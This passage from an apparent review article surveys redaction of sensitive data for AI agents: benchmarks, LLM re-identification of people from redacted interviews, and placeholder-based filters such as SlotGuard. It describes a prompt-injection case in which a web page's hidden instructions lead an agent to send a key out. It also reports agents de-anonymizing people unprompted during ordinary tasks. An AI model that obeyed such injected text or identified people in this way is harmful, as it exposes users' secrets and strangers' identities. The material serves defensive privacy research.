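The policy forbids "unauthorized" access but doesn't say who is authorized. Jim presumably is, because he can't find a loan without knowing the terms, while a rival bidder for the land is not. RedacBench therefore tests whether a redactor can apply a description of sensitive content, but it doesn't consider who will read the result.

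### What rewriting removes and what it costs

Jeon and colleagues compared two methods with 11 language models. In masking, the model hides the words that break the policy. In rewriting, it lists everything that breaks the policy, then replaces those details with vaguer wording, such as "the employee" for a name. It can then repeat the process on its own output. The table gives the scores for four of the models.

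| Score | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, masking | 38.9% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 51.6% |
| Security, one rewrite | 72.3% | 63.4% | 59.5% | 63.5% |
| Security, two rewrites | 77.1% | 80.9% | 68.5% | 75.8% |
| Utility, masking | 80.2% | 75.8% | 78.3% | 72.8% |
| Utility, one rewrite | 48.7% | 57.2% | 68.6% | 59.1% |
| Utility, two rewrites | 45.6% | 37.6% | 55.8% | 44.4% |

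Across all 11 models, masking removed between 35.9% and 51.6% of the sensitive propositions. GPT-5-mini had the highest security score, 80.9% after two rewrites, but by then it had also lost 62.4% of the harmless information. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run inside a company, did about as well as much larger models. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Some of the loss of harmless information is avoidable. When the researchers redacted the texts by hand, one version removed 62.8% of the sensitive propositions and kept 85.2% of the harmless ones. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B kept less than 60% of the harmless propositions when they removed a similar share of the sensitive ones. But the advantage of redacting by hand shrank as the researchers removed more. When they removed 72.6% of the sensitive propositions, they kept 57.5% of the harmless ones, only about nine points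 more than GPT-5. In many emails, removing the confidential facts probably damages the useful ones because the two are so closely connected.

The percentages depend on which model judges the texts. GPT-4.1-mini scored one set of masked texts at 36.4% for security and 82.0% for utility. GPT-5 scored the same texts at 86.6% and 36.8%, because it required stronger evidence to count a proposition as still following from the text. Jeon and colleagues checked GPT-4.1-mini on original texts and on texts without the relevant evidence, and it was wrong less than 3% of the time. Neither check covers half-redacted text, where such judgements are hardest. All five judges they tried scored rewriting higher than masking on security and lower on utility, so this trade-off is better established than the claim that masking leaves most secrets in place.

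Rewriting can also introduce errors. In texts that GPT-4.1 rewrote, 150 of 4,460 statements (3.4%) had no support in the original. Another Enron email praises an employee whose work mattered partly because of the "size of the west desk positions", meaning how much money the trading desk had at stake. GPT-4.1-mini changed this to the scope of the team's responsibilities. As with a false drug dose, an agent would have no reason to question the new wording.

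Redaction is also harder for agents because their context arrives in pieces. When GPT-4.1-nano redacted each text a few sentences at a time, with the earlier pieces still in view, security fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to the model not yet having seen later sentences that would have shown why an earlier one was sensitive. But utility rose from 52.6% to 60.9%, so the model was also deleting less.

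### Where people disagree

In RedacBench, the labels determine whether each proposition is sensitive. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan et al., 2026) examines how much people agree on such labels. A team at the network security company A10 Networks assembled 200 documents, ranging from tax forms and medical reports to server logs, of which 101 were based on real documents and 99 were synthetic. The labels divide the text into mandatory items, such as API keys, which a redactor must always remove; contextual items, which may or may not be sensitive; and safe text. The figures in a quarterly report, for example, are contextual because they may be harmless unless a heading marks the report as an internal memo.

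The benchmark's R-Score gives credit for mandatory items and makes contextual ones optional:

R-Score = mandatory items covered / (all mandatory items + penalties for half-covered contextual items + penalties for deleting safe text)

Suppose a document has four mandatory items. A redactor covers three completely and half of the fourth, for 3.5 points. It also covers 60% of a contextual item, for a penalty of 0.4, and deletes one piece of safe text, for a penalty of 1. Its R-Score is 3.5 / (4 + 0.4 + 1) = 0.65. Covering the whole contextual item or leaving it alone would have avoided the 0.4 penalty. If a redactor deletes all the safe text between two items, the penalty is 2 instead of 1, unless the gap is very short.

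In the user study, 85 US adults with university degrees redacted passages from everyday documents such as emails, forms and letters. They removed 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the safe text alone, but they removed only 47.7% of the contextual items. Some participants removed nearly all of these and others hardly any. Two participants chosen at random would disagree on whether to redact a typical contextual item about a third of the time.

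The participants had to decide from the type of document, without the knowledge an employee would have of the company and the recipient. Under contextual integrity, whether information is confidential often has no answer until someone supplies those details, so this result doesn't show that people can't agree on what is confidential.

The table shows average R-Scores. The second column covers 48 documents from the user study, and its human score comes from the participants' majority decisions.

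| Redactor | All documents | User study | Code | Logs | Terminal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| People | – | 0.77 | – | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score of the 35 entries. The two large models slightly outscored the participants, who were not experts and lost points mainly by deleting too much or marking items imprecisely. All three detectors did poorly on logs, which agents read constantly. Privacy Filter is far smaller than the two large models but beat both on code.

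These scores measure little of how well a redactor protects merger plans or designs. A redactor that ignored every contextual item would usually score just as well, and for code the benchmark assumes that administrators have already dealt with intellectual property. A high R-Score mainly means that a redactor removes personal data and credentials without unnecessarily damaging the rest.

### Giving the detector written definitions

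A company that knows what it wants to protect can describe it, and *ASIRF* (Priyadarshini and Ghanem, 2026) presents a system that uses such descriptions to find sensitive information in text. The system first classifies a text by field, such as finance or healthcare. It then retrieves the written definitions that fit, and a language model extracts the matching values. An expert can add a new field by writing a few dozen definitions, without retraining the model.

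The ASIRF paper tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on eight datasets and compared each of the 80 combinations with OpenAI's Privacy Filter. ASIRF had higher recall in 68 of them. That count is generous because ASIRF has two versions, one with three separate model calls and one with a single call, and a combination counts as a win if either version beat the filter. By the paper's recall figures, the three-call version won 63 on its own and the single-call version won 64.

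The choice of data also favours ASIRF. Five of the eight datasets are synthetic texts made for the study, and the collection of definitions includes entries written for particular datasets. ASIRF won all 50 combinations on those five datasets and 18 of 30 on the other three. It won 9 of 10 on the credentials in CredData, but only 9 of 20 on the synthetic texts in PII-Masking-300k and SPY. Privacy Filter had an advantage on those two because its training data resembled them.

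Higher recall sometimes came with more wrong deletions. Of the models used in the three-call version, Ministral-14B had the best recall on most datasets, but its precision was lower than Privacy Filter's on seven of the eight. On the finance texts it found 80.1% of the sensitive values, compared with the filter's 27.0%, but only about half of what it flagged was sensitive. The single-call version with Qwen3-8B did better overall, with higher recall than the filter on all eight datasets and higher precision on six, so a company doesn't have to accept more false alarms to benefit from this design.

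It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the definitions. For one dataset, about a fictional archive with invented categories, Priyadarshini and Ghanem switched off the lookup:

| Model | Recall with definitions | Recall without |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-14B | 90.8% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3% | 75.0% |

The definitions added 21 points for one model and about 3 for each of the others. Privacy Filter found only 21.7% of the values in these texts, so most of ASIRF's lead there came from using a general language model, which could often identify sensitive values from the text alone.

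Another approach is to train a model to follow rules it hasn't seen before. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning*, Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a large model write redaction rules and matching examples, then trained the much smaller Phi-3.5 on them. The rules cover material such as contract terms and a firm's own methods, and the trained model gives a reason for each redaction so that an auditor can check it. The researchers, who work for the IT services company Mphasis, report that it redacts over 95% of sensitive instances. They don't report precision or the number of test documents, so this is weak evidence that the problem is close to solved.

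### How far a better policy can go

Written policies help with anything a company can name, such as a project's codename or the fields of a price list. Naming local identifiers also helped at Texas Children's Hospital. A company can also use a policy to settle some of the disagreement in the user study, for example by declaring draft budgets confidential. Fu and colleagues note that privacy norms vary between organisations, which is a good reason for each to write its own policy.

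Policies seem less able to cover facts that a reader has to infer. RedacBench makes the task easier in one respect, because it derived its policies from the same texts that the models then redacted. A real policy usually exists before the email is written. Even so, the models had to lose much of the harmless content to remove most of the sensitive facts. Better models may lose less, and the hand-redacted versions show that this is possible.

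A more specific policy could help, but it would have to describe the secrets it protects, which is a problem for the most sensitive ones. A policy that lists a particular merger as secret, for example, needs as much protection as the deal itself, so the redactor has to run somewhere the company trusts. The employee who maintains the policy may also not be allowed to know about the merger.

Sensitivity also changes with time and recipient. The 42 may be secret until the deal closes and appear in a public filing a month later. An agent program could also give the redactor the date, recipient and purpose of a message, which contextual integrity suggests would help more than adding definitions. But the redactor would still need to know about the deal. The people running the redactor often know about it, and they can block the agent's access to the deal's folder without describing every sentence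 in it.

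## Identifying people after their names are removed

A company can block its agent from opening the folder for a secret deal, but an agent that books appointments or checks insurance claims has to read about people. Redaction can remove their names, addresses and numbers, but the remaining text may still match only one person.

### How a few details single someone out

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still contains "37-year-old", "female", "nephrologist" (a kidney specialist) and "Brisbane". All four are quasi-identifiers, since none identifies anyone alone. The table adds these four and an extra detail one at a time. Its numbers are invented but plausible.

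| Detail added | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in Brisbane | 2,500,000 |
| Female | 1,250,000 |
| Aged 37 | 18,000 |
| Nephrologist | 2 |
| Moved from Perth last year | 1 |

Knowing her sex only halves the pool of possible people, while knowing her occupation divides it by 9,000. But 22 independent details that each halve the pool are together enough to single out one person in 2.5 million, because 2²² is about 4.2 million.

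To name the one person who fits the remaining details, someone needs a second source that gives the name alongside some of those details, such as a hospital's staff page.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who made this problem widely known, estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of people in the United States. Philippe Golle later estimated 63%, a figure that Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*.

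Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that people's tastes, like their demographics, can identify them. Netflix had published its customers' film ratings without names for a prize competition. The two researchers linked some of these customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films for each. AI agents can now do this kind of matching with less information. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents identified 79.2% of people in a version of the Netflix test with very few clues, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

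### Facts that nobody wrote down

Sweeney and the Netflix researchers worked with tables, in which every record has the same fields. Ordinary text has no such fields, so someone first has to infer that information from the writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could do this by asking nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income, from 520 Reddit users' comments. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time.

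One of their examples is a comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. A named-entity recogniser would find nothing to remove in the comment.

The researchers then masked the places, dates, ages, organisations and other entities that a commercial Microsoft tool could find. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Masking worked best on facts that the comments stated more or less outright, where accuracy across the attributes tested fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For facts that took some reasoning to infer, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%.

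The researchers labelled the profiles themselves without asking the Reddit users, so these figures measure agreement with human readers. Knowing that someone lives in Melbourne also leaves millions of candidates. But a table like the one above requires attributes like these, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. The company redacted some details before publishing them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists who discussed work they had published. Language models with web search matched six of these 24 interviews to specific publications. Some were dissertations, which have one author, so the match identified the scientist. A match to a paper with several authors only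 narrows the search to those people.

Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. These scientists were identifiable from a combination of details rather than any single word, because their descriptions of methods, timelines and teams matched the publications on many points. The interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out some of the most useful details.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people said would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills.

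Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named a person for 11 of them and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names to be right, a precision of 82%. Nobody can confirm these nine, or Li's six, without asking the scientists. Li's six are 4.8% of all 125 scientists, and the nine are 7.2%.

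Lermen and colleagues tested the method on 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities they knew because the members had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, usernames and links from summaries of their posts but kept details such as employers and interests. The agent then identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

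### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, built a larger test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to invent an interview with each person, with questions like those in Anthropic's interviews. The researchers then reviewed and redacted direct identifiers, including all personal names. Thirty people who read a mixture of real and invented interviews could not tell them apart.

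Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of language models, 11 with web search and 4 without. They told the models to identify the speaker in each interview and blocked search results from r/IAmA. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can run without a provider watching for misuse.

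Three open models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Even with search available, Kimi K3 often relied on memory. In about half of its correct answers, it searched for the person's name before the name had appeared in any search result. Cutting off web access would therefore prevent only some identifications.

For the models that could search, the hard part was finding the right page. When the results included a page that named the person, the models answered correctly 91.2% of the time. But even the best configuration found such a page for only 53.3% of the people.

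The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which answers were right. Each model could suggest several names, and for six of the stronger configurations only 18% to 45% of all suggestions were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high confidence. Someone with a thousand transcripts could therefore ignore the less confident suggestions and act on the rest.

The scoring was loose enough to inflate the results. A suggested name counted as correct if its spelling scored at least 0.80 for similarity to the correct name. By the usual formula, "Michael Jones" scores 0.91 against "Michael Brown" and would pass. The inflation is probably small, because a wrong guess would resemble the correct name only by chance.

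Identification rates varied widely by occupation. Counting only high-confidence answers, the configurations identified 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are easy to find online and together usually fit one person, while many actors share the same credits.

### Why 48% in one test and 3.4% in another

Wen and Li also searched for the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and ended up with 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

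| | AgentDoxx | Anthropic's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 822 who had posted about themselves and had public pages | 1,250 workers, scientists and creative professionals |
| Text | Written by a model from those pages | Real answers |
| True identities | Known | Unknown |
| Counted as a success | The right name was among the answers | The same name came up in at least three of four runs |
| Result | 47.0% to 48.3% for the five best configurations | 43 people (3.4%) |

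The choice of people probably explains much of the gap. Everyone in AgentDoxx had a public page, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. Many people in the real interviews may have little about their work online. The text also differed, because Wen and Li told the model to include as many facts about each person as it naturally could, whereas a real interviewee may mention only a few.

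The true rate could be higher or lower than 3.4%. In the first pass over the real interviews, GPT-5.4-mini gave a confident answer for 124. Sixty of those answers were the published dataset itself, and three were businesses. Wen and Li repeated the search for the rest and kept names that came up consistently. This removes lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake four times, and the check discards people whom the model found only once. The stronger models in the AgentDoxx test might have found more. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) checked the same 1,250 interviews differently and counted 53 identifications, including some where the evidence led only to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

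A low share of findable people also makes each answer less trustworthy. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = π × T / (π × T + π × F + (1 − π) × N)

Here π is the share of people who can be found at all. T is the share of those people the attack names correctly, F is the share it confuses with someone else, and N is the share of unfindable people for whom it names somebody anyway. Suppose T is 50%, F is 5% and N is 2%. If everyone can be found, 91% of the names are right. If only one person in 20 can be found, 54% are right, and the other 46% belong to people who have nothing to do with the text. Tests in which everyone can be found, like the one on Hacker News, leave out this problem.

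The real interviews are the better guide to an ordinary person's risk of being identified from redacted text, and they suggest a risk of a few percent with the models tested. The risk for someone with a prominent job and a detailed web page is closer to the AgentDoxx results.

### How much masking helps

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 of the AgentDoxx interviews. At least one of 12 configurations had already identified the person interviewed in each. The table shows how often those configurations still named the right person with the defences in place.

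| Change to the interviews | Average accuracy | Best configuration | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 62.0% | 85.3% | 0.42% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% | 1.50% |
| A trained model deletes revealing passages | 35.1% | 55.9% | 2.64% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% | 56.6% | 0.85% |

Presidio, the pattern-and-name detector, had little left to find, because the reviewers had already removed the direct identifiers. The remaining text identified people mostly through ordinary wording, such as a description of a job combined with a project and the years it took.

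Wen and Li report that at least one of the 12 configurations still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews after masking, which is also Kimi K3's score alone. Both figures can be right only if the other 11 configurations identified nobody whom Kimi K3 missed. Before masking, they did identify people it missed, so the true figure for "at least one" may be somewhat higher.

The 85.3% does not apply to all 822 people, though. Of these, 506 had been identified by at least one configuration. Kimi K3 identified 97.2% of the people in the sample but at most 78% of the 506, so the sample contains an unusually large share of easy cases. If masking failed for 85.3% of the 506, about 430 people would remain identifiable, or just over half of the 822, but the real number is probably lower.

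The passage-deleting model was small enough to run on a company's own computers. Wen and Li trained it on records of earlier attacks, including which details the attacking models had searched for, so it learned to mark combinations of facts that a list of entity types would miss. It reduced the attacking models' average accuracy far more than Presidio did, but deleted about six times as much text.

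False details prevented identification about as well as deletion did and changed less text, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

### Rewriting the text

A program can make revealing details vaguer instead of deleting them. In AURA, a system by Li and colleagues, a model with web search first lists the details that could help someone identify the speaker. The system then masks the passages that contain those details. A language model writes several possible replacements for each masked passage, and the program picks the one that reveals the least, breaking ties by how much useful content survives.

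AURA was tested on the 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection that agents had been able to trace to their speakers. Three models with web search tried to identify the speakers again after each kind of treatment. The last column shows how much of the content a researcher could still use, measured as the share of 4,758 pairs that another model could still recover. Each pair links a fact about the speaker's background to something the speaker said.

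| Treatment | Speakers identified, of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

Most of AURA's protection seems to come from picking out the risky details separately for each person. When it used a fixed list of eight attributes instead, such as age, location and occupation, the models identified between 3 and 14 speakers. For a single rewrite, the more detailed instructions protected people less well than the brief ones, possibly because the detailed ones also specified what to preserve.

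These results are encouraging because two of the AURA versions ran on open models that a company could host itself. But with only 53 interviews, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of around 6%. The strongest of the three attacking models was GPT-5.4-mini, and Li and colleagues did not test AURA against Kimi K3 or the other leaders in AgentDoxx. In AgentDoxx, several models still identified about two thirds of the speakers after masking and paraphrasing, although the paraphrasing did not target the details that could identify each person.

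AURA also removes about a quarter of the content pairs. Replacing "a hospital in Leeds" with "a large employer" may not matter to a researcher studying attitudes to AI, but an agent arranging a referral must be able to identify the hospital.

### Everyone else in the document

The interview tests concern one speaker per text, but a medical record or a court judgment describes several people. Oh and colleagues built SPIA, a benchmark that measures protection for each person, covering 675 documents and 1,712 people. Human annotators, helped by a language model on some documents, recorded which of 15 kinds of personal information a reader could infer about each person. After redaction, a language model tries to infer the same information from the text.

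Two scores measure how much redaction reduces what can be inferred about people. For each person, let O be the number of facts that a reader could infer from the original text, and A the number that the model can still infer after redaction. The collective score is 1 − (total A / total O), with both totals taken over all people. The individual score is the average of 1 − A/O across people.

Suppose a judgment reveals eight facts about the applicant and two about a witness. After redaction, a model can still infer two facts about each person. The collective score is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The individual score is the average of 75% for the applicant and 0% for the witness, or 37.5%. Testing only the applicant would give a score of 75%.

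On 144 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, a classifier trained for such texts fully masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but its collective score was only 33.0%. GPT-4.1 scored 67.4% when instructed to redact. A method that repeatedly rewrites the text to protect one chosen person protected the other people less well. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47.2% of the facts about applicants and 36.2% of the facts about everyone.

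Oh and colleagues give every fact equal weight, so a reader who can tell a witness's sex from the word "she" counts as much as one who can recover the name. Their score measures how many quasi-identifiers are left, but the damage depends on which ones. A score of 33.0% therefore does not mean that two thirds of the people could be named.

### How short is the list of suspects?

A hospital sharing a redacted record may want to know how far an outsider could narrow down the patient's identity. Huang and colleagues offer a way to estimate this with a statistical guarantee, using a general technique called conformal prediction.

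The hospital first runs an attack on documents whose subjects it knows. Suppose the attack ranks candidates for 99 such documents, and the right person is among the top 12 for 95 of them. When the hospital runs the same attack on a new document of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that the right person will be among the top 12. This is because, if all 100 documents are ordered by how hard their subjects are to identify, the new one is equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 easiest. Huang and colleagues' main version uses the attack's estimated probabilities instead of ranks, so the list can be shorter for some documents than for others.

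They tried it on 1,268 human rights judgments. The table shows how the median length of the list depended on what the attacker knew about each candidate.

| What the attacker knows | Standard redaction | Quasi-identifiers masked |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case details | 1,268 | 1,268 |
| Keywords from the case | 1 | 4 |
| Text of the case | 1 | 1 |

Whether the same redacted judgment was nearly untraceable or fully exposed thus depended on what else the attacker knew. Charpentier and Lison (2025) found a similar dependence in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*. Their model recovered about 15% of the masked passages in such judgments with general background documents and 57% with access to the original judgments.

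The guarantee covers only the attack that the hospital tested. When Huang and colleagues set the length of the list using detailed profiles of bloggers and then gave the attacker less detailed ones, the list included the right person 83.5% of the time instead of the promised 95%. A newer model would also require a new test. And since the 95% is an average over many documents, a few patients may be much easier to find than the rest. Even so, a privacy officer learns more from a list of four suspects than from a recall of 97%.

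### Clinical histories

Suppose the 37-year-old nephrologist is a patient in the United States. Safe Harbor redaction would remove her city but could leave her state, age, sex, occupation and diagnosis. A colleague who had noticed her absence from work could probably recognise her from those details. A rare disease or an unusual accident can reduce the number of possible matches as much as her occupation does.

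In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied whether medical question-answering systems repeat such details. They added invented sensitive facts to published case reports and asked questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. In their example, the patient has untreated depression, lives in a car and has no refrigerator for injectable medicine. One answer repeats all of this, while a safer one mentions only "proper medication storage" and a need for support, and neither contains a name or number. Med42-v2-8B, a small medical model, had a leakage rate of 72.8% without protection. Further training reduced the rate to 38.9% and made the answers more useful.

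Guan and colleagues counted sensitive facts in answers and did not try to identify any patients. The interview experiments also do not show how often patients could be identified. They succeeded largely because people's jobs appear on public web pages, and most people's diagnoses do not. Patients whose illness or accident was in the news are an exception. Others are more likely to be identified by a neighbour, relative or colleague who already knows part of the story, and web-search tests do not measure what such people know.

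### When this matters for an agent

For most tasks, the model provider has little reason to work out who a redacted record describes. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each person, so identifying the subjects of a million records would cost $1 million to $4 million. But someone interested in one person, such as a dishonest employee with access to the logs or a thief who has copied them, would pay only a few dollars. This low cost may also make it harder to treat redacted text as anonymous under European law.

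If the provider's customer is a clinic in a small town, a person's age and occupation may be enough to identify them, because there are only a few thousand candidates instead of a whole country's population.

An agent's context can make people easier to identify by combining details from several sources. Lermen and colleagues measured how this helps an attacker by matching pairs of Reddit profiles that belonged to the same person, using only the films each profile discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. An agent that reads a patient's referral letter, appointment history and insurance file collects far more detail about the patient than any one of them contains, even if a redactor has cleaned each file well.

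An agent may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked text to real people during ordinary tasks. If an agent has web search, its queries can also send the revealing details to a search company. When Wen and Li told their models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already entered its context through search results. A clinic can avoid much of this by not giving web search to an agent that reads patient records.

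Credentials don't carry this risk, because a random API key has no connection to the words around it. Once a redactor has removed every copy, nobody can work out the key from the remaining text. In the reminder-text task from the start, a good secret scanner would fully protect the key, but the patient's clinic, appointment times and reason for visiting could still reveal who the patient is. Re-identification also matters little when the reader is entitled to know who the person is, such as when a clinic runs the model on its own computers for the staff who treat that patient.

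## Redacting what an agent sends to its model

A secret scanner can keep an API key from the model provider only if it scans the key before the key leaves the laptop. In the reminder-text task, the key came from a command, the patient's details came from a database, and the product plan came from a file. A filter that checked only what the developer typed would have let all three through.

### Where the filter sits

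The table lists five places for a filter, most of which Xia and Park compare in their work on SlotGuard.

| Position | Text that reaches the filter | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt box | What the user types | No tool outputs |
| File layer, between the agent program and the disk | File paths and contents | No command output, database rows or typed text |
| Agent program | Prompts, tool calls and tool outputs, one at a time | Developers must build it into each agent program |
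| Gateway to the provider | Complete requests from every agent that uses the gateway | Little information about which tool produced the text |
| Network proxy | Complete requests from many programs | As for the gateway, and the computer may have to trust the proxy to decrypt its traffic |

Xia and Park mainly run SlotGuard in the agent program, where it can redact a tool's output before it joins the conversation and restore the real values when a tool needs them. A filter there could also consider the command that produced the output, which would help it catch values that detectors miss when the surrounding text doesn't indicate what they are.

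A gateway is a useful second check because it covers agents whose own filter is missing or switched off. But if both filters use the same rules, they will miss the same keys.

The filter's position also determines which stored copies contain real values. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the filter between the code that assembles the prompt and the code that calls the model, so the company's logs and monitoring records contain the same placeholders that the provider receives.

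One test compared four designs on 100 invented résumés containing 900 personal details. One design used patterns plus a search for the applicant's name, which the program already had. It took 0.2 milliseconds per résumé and found 88.9% of the details, but it missed every referee's name. The other three added named-entity recognition, found all 900 details and took 13 to 38 milliseconds. Their perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, because the résumés all had the same layout and used only five referees' names between them. The timings are more useful, since a typical model call took 9,120 milliseconds and even the slowest filter added less than half a percent to that.

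Searching for a known name should also work well for agents. A clinic's program usually has the name of the patient a task concerns, so it can search every tool output for that name, even where a recogniser would miss it.

### One command, from replacement to restoration

Suppose an agent runs `ps` to find a stalled program and then has to restart it. The steps below follow SlotGuard's design and adapt Xia and Park's example, using short, made-up keys.

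1. On the laptop, `ps` prints `AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-9f3c81d2}" uv run python experiment.py --resume`. The value after `:-` is a fallback, which the shell uses if the key has no other value. Here it is the real key.
2. The filter has a rule for fallback values like this one. It makes up a false key in the same format, `4b7e02a6`, stores the pair in a table on the laptop and puts the false key in the text.
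3. The provider receives the line with the false key. The model replies with a command to restart the program and copies `4b7e02a6` into it.
4. The agent program finds `4b7e02a6` in the table and passes the real key to the new process, without writing it into the conversation.
5. The restarted program's output goes through the filter too. If it prints the key, the filter can find `9f3c81d2` by exact match, because the table now contains it.

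Before restoring a file path, SlotGuard checks that the placeholder is in the table, has the expected type and leads to a folder the agent may use. It restored all 9,229 test paths correctly and rejected all 64 invalid requests that Xia and Park made up. In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, it failed to stop one, the path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, where many computers keep a private login key.

Models don't always copy a placeholder exactly. *PromptGraph* (2026), another redaction system, leaves a placeholder unresolved if the model has altered it or made it up. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026), a similar tool for chat assistants, is more lenient. If it has replaced a real name with "Ashley Wise" and the answer mentions only "Ashley", it can still restore the real name. It doesn't try partial matches if it has already found the full surrogate name, since it might then also change "Ashley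 County". This leniency suits a chat answer that a person will read, but in a command, a wrong guess could open another patient's record.

SurrogateShield also keeps two copies of each conversation, one with real values for the user and one with surrogates for the provider. If it kept only the user's copy, the next request would include real names that the filter would have to catch again.

Restoration creates a new risk if an attacker can influence the agent. A web page might contain hidden instructions to send the key to an outside address. The model has only the false key, but if it writes a command to send that key, the agent program could substitute the real one. Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard can't prevent this kind of theft. Restoring a key only in requests to the service that issued it would make the theft harder.

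### How much still gets out

Agyemang and colleagues measured what sensitive content remained in outgoing requests after different kinds of protection. They generated 1,300 prompts from templates, containing 4,014 labelled spans. The prompts contained personal data, secrets in settings files and code, descriptions that imply someone's identity, or proprietary code.

An exact leak is a labelled span that survives redaction in full. If only a fragment of at least four characters survives, the leak is partial. The combined rate counts both kinds.

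Besides redaction, the study tested two methods in detail. In rephrasing, a small model on the laptop rewrites the prompt to remove identifying details. In local routing, a small model decides whether a request is simple enough to answer on the laptop. If it is, nothing goes to the provider. Each cell below gives the exact rate, then the combined rate.

| Protection | Personal data | Secrets | Implied identity | Proprietary code |
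|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 7.0% / 15.3% | 16.2% / 31.8% | 11.4% / 95.0% | 42.8% / 58.5% |
| Redaction and rephrasing | 6.8% / 13.9% | 21.4% / 31.6% | 16.4% / 94.1% | 30.1% / 55.8% |
| Local routing | 6.3% / 6.3% | 24.2% / 24.2% | 46.8% / 46.8% | 59.9% / 59.9% |
| Local routing and redaction | 0.0% / 1.2% | 4.2% / 6.3% | 6.4% / 44.5% | 28.5% / 38.1% |
| All three | 0.0% / 0.6% | 3.6% / 6.4% | 0.0% / 43.6% | 12.3% / 31.3% |

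Redaction here means pattern matching plus Presidio's named-entity recognition. With pattern matching alone, the combined rate for personal data was 81.2%. Adding a rule for one company's employee numbers cut the exact leak rate for those numbers from 79.8% to zero.

Rephrasing helped mainly with proprietary code and added 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per request. It appears to have made exact leaks of secrets more common, but that comparison may mix results from two versions of the paper's detector. Elsewhere the paper gives an exact leak rate of 24.4% for secrets with redaction alone, and the rate with rephrasing was lower than that.

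Local routing did much more, with the small model keeping 94.4% of the personal-data prompts on the laptop, 74.7% of those with secrets, 54.0% of those with implied identities and 38.0% of those with code. Agyemang and colleagues attribute the 94.4% to the simple language of their templates, so real requests would probably stay local less often. They don't report how good the small model's answers were.

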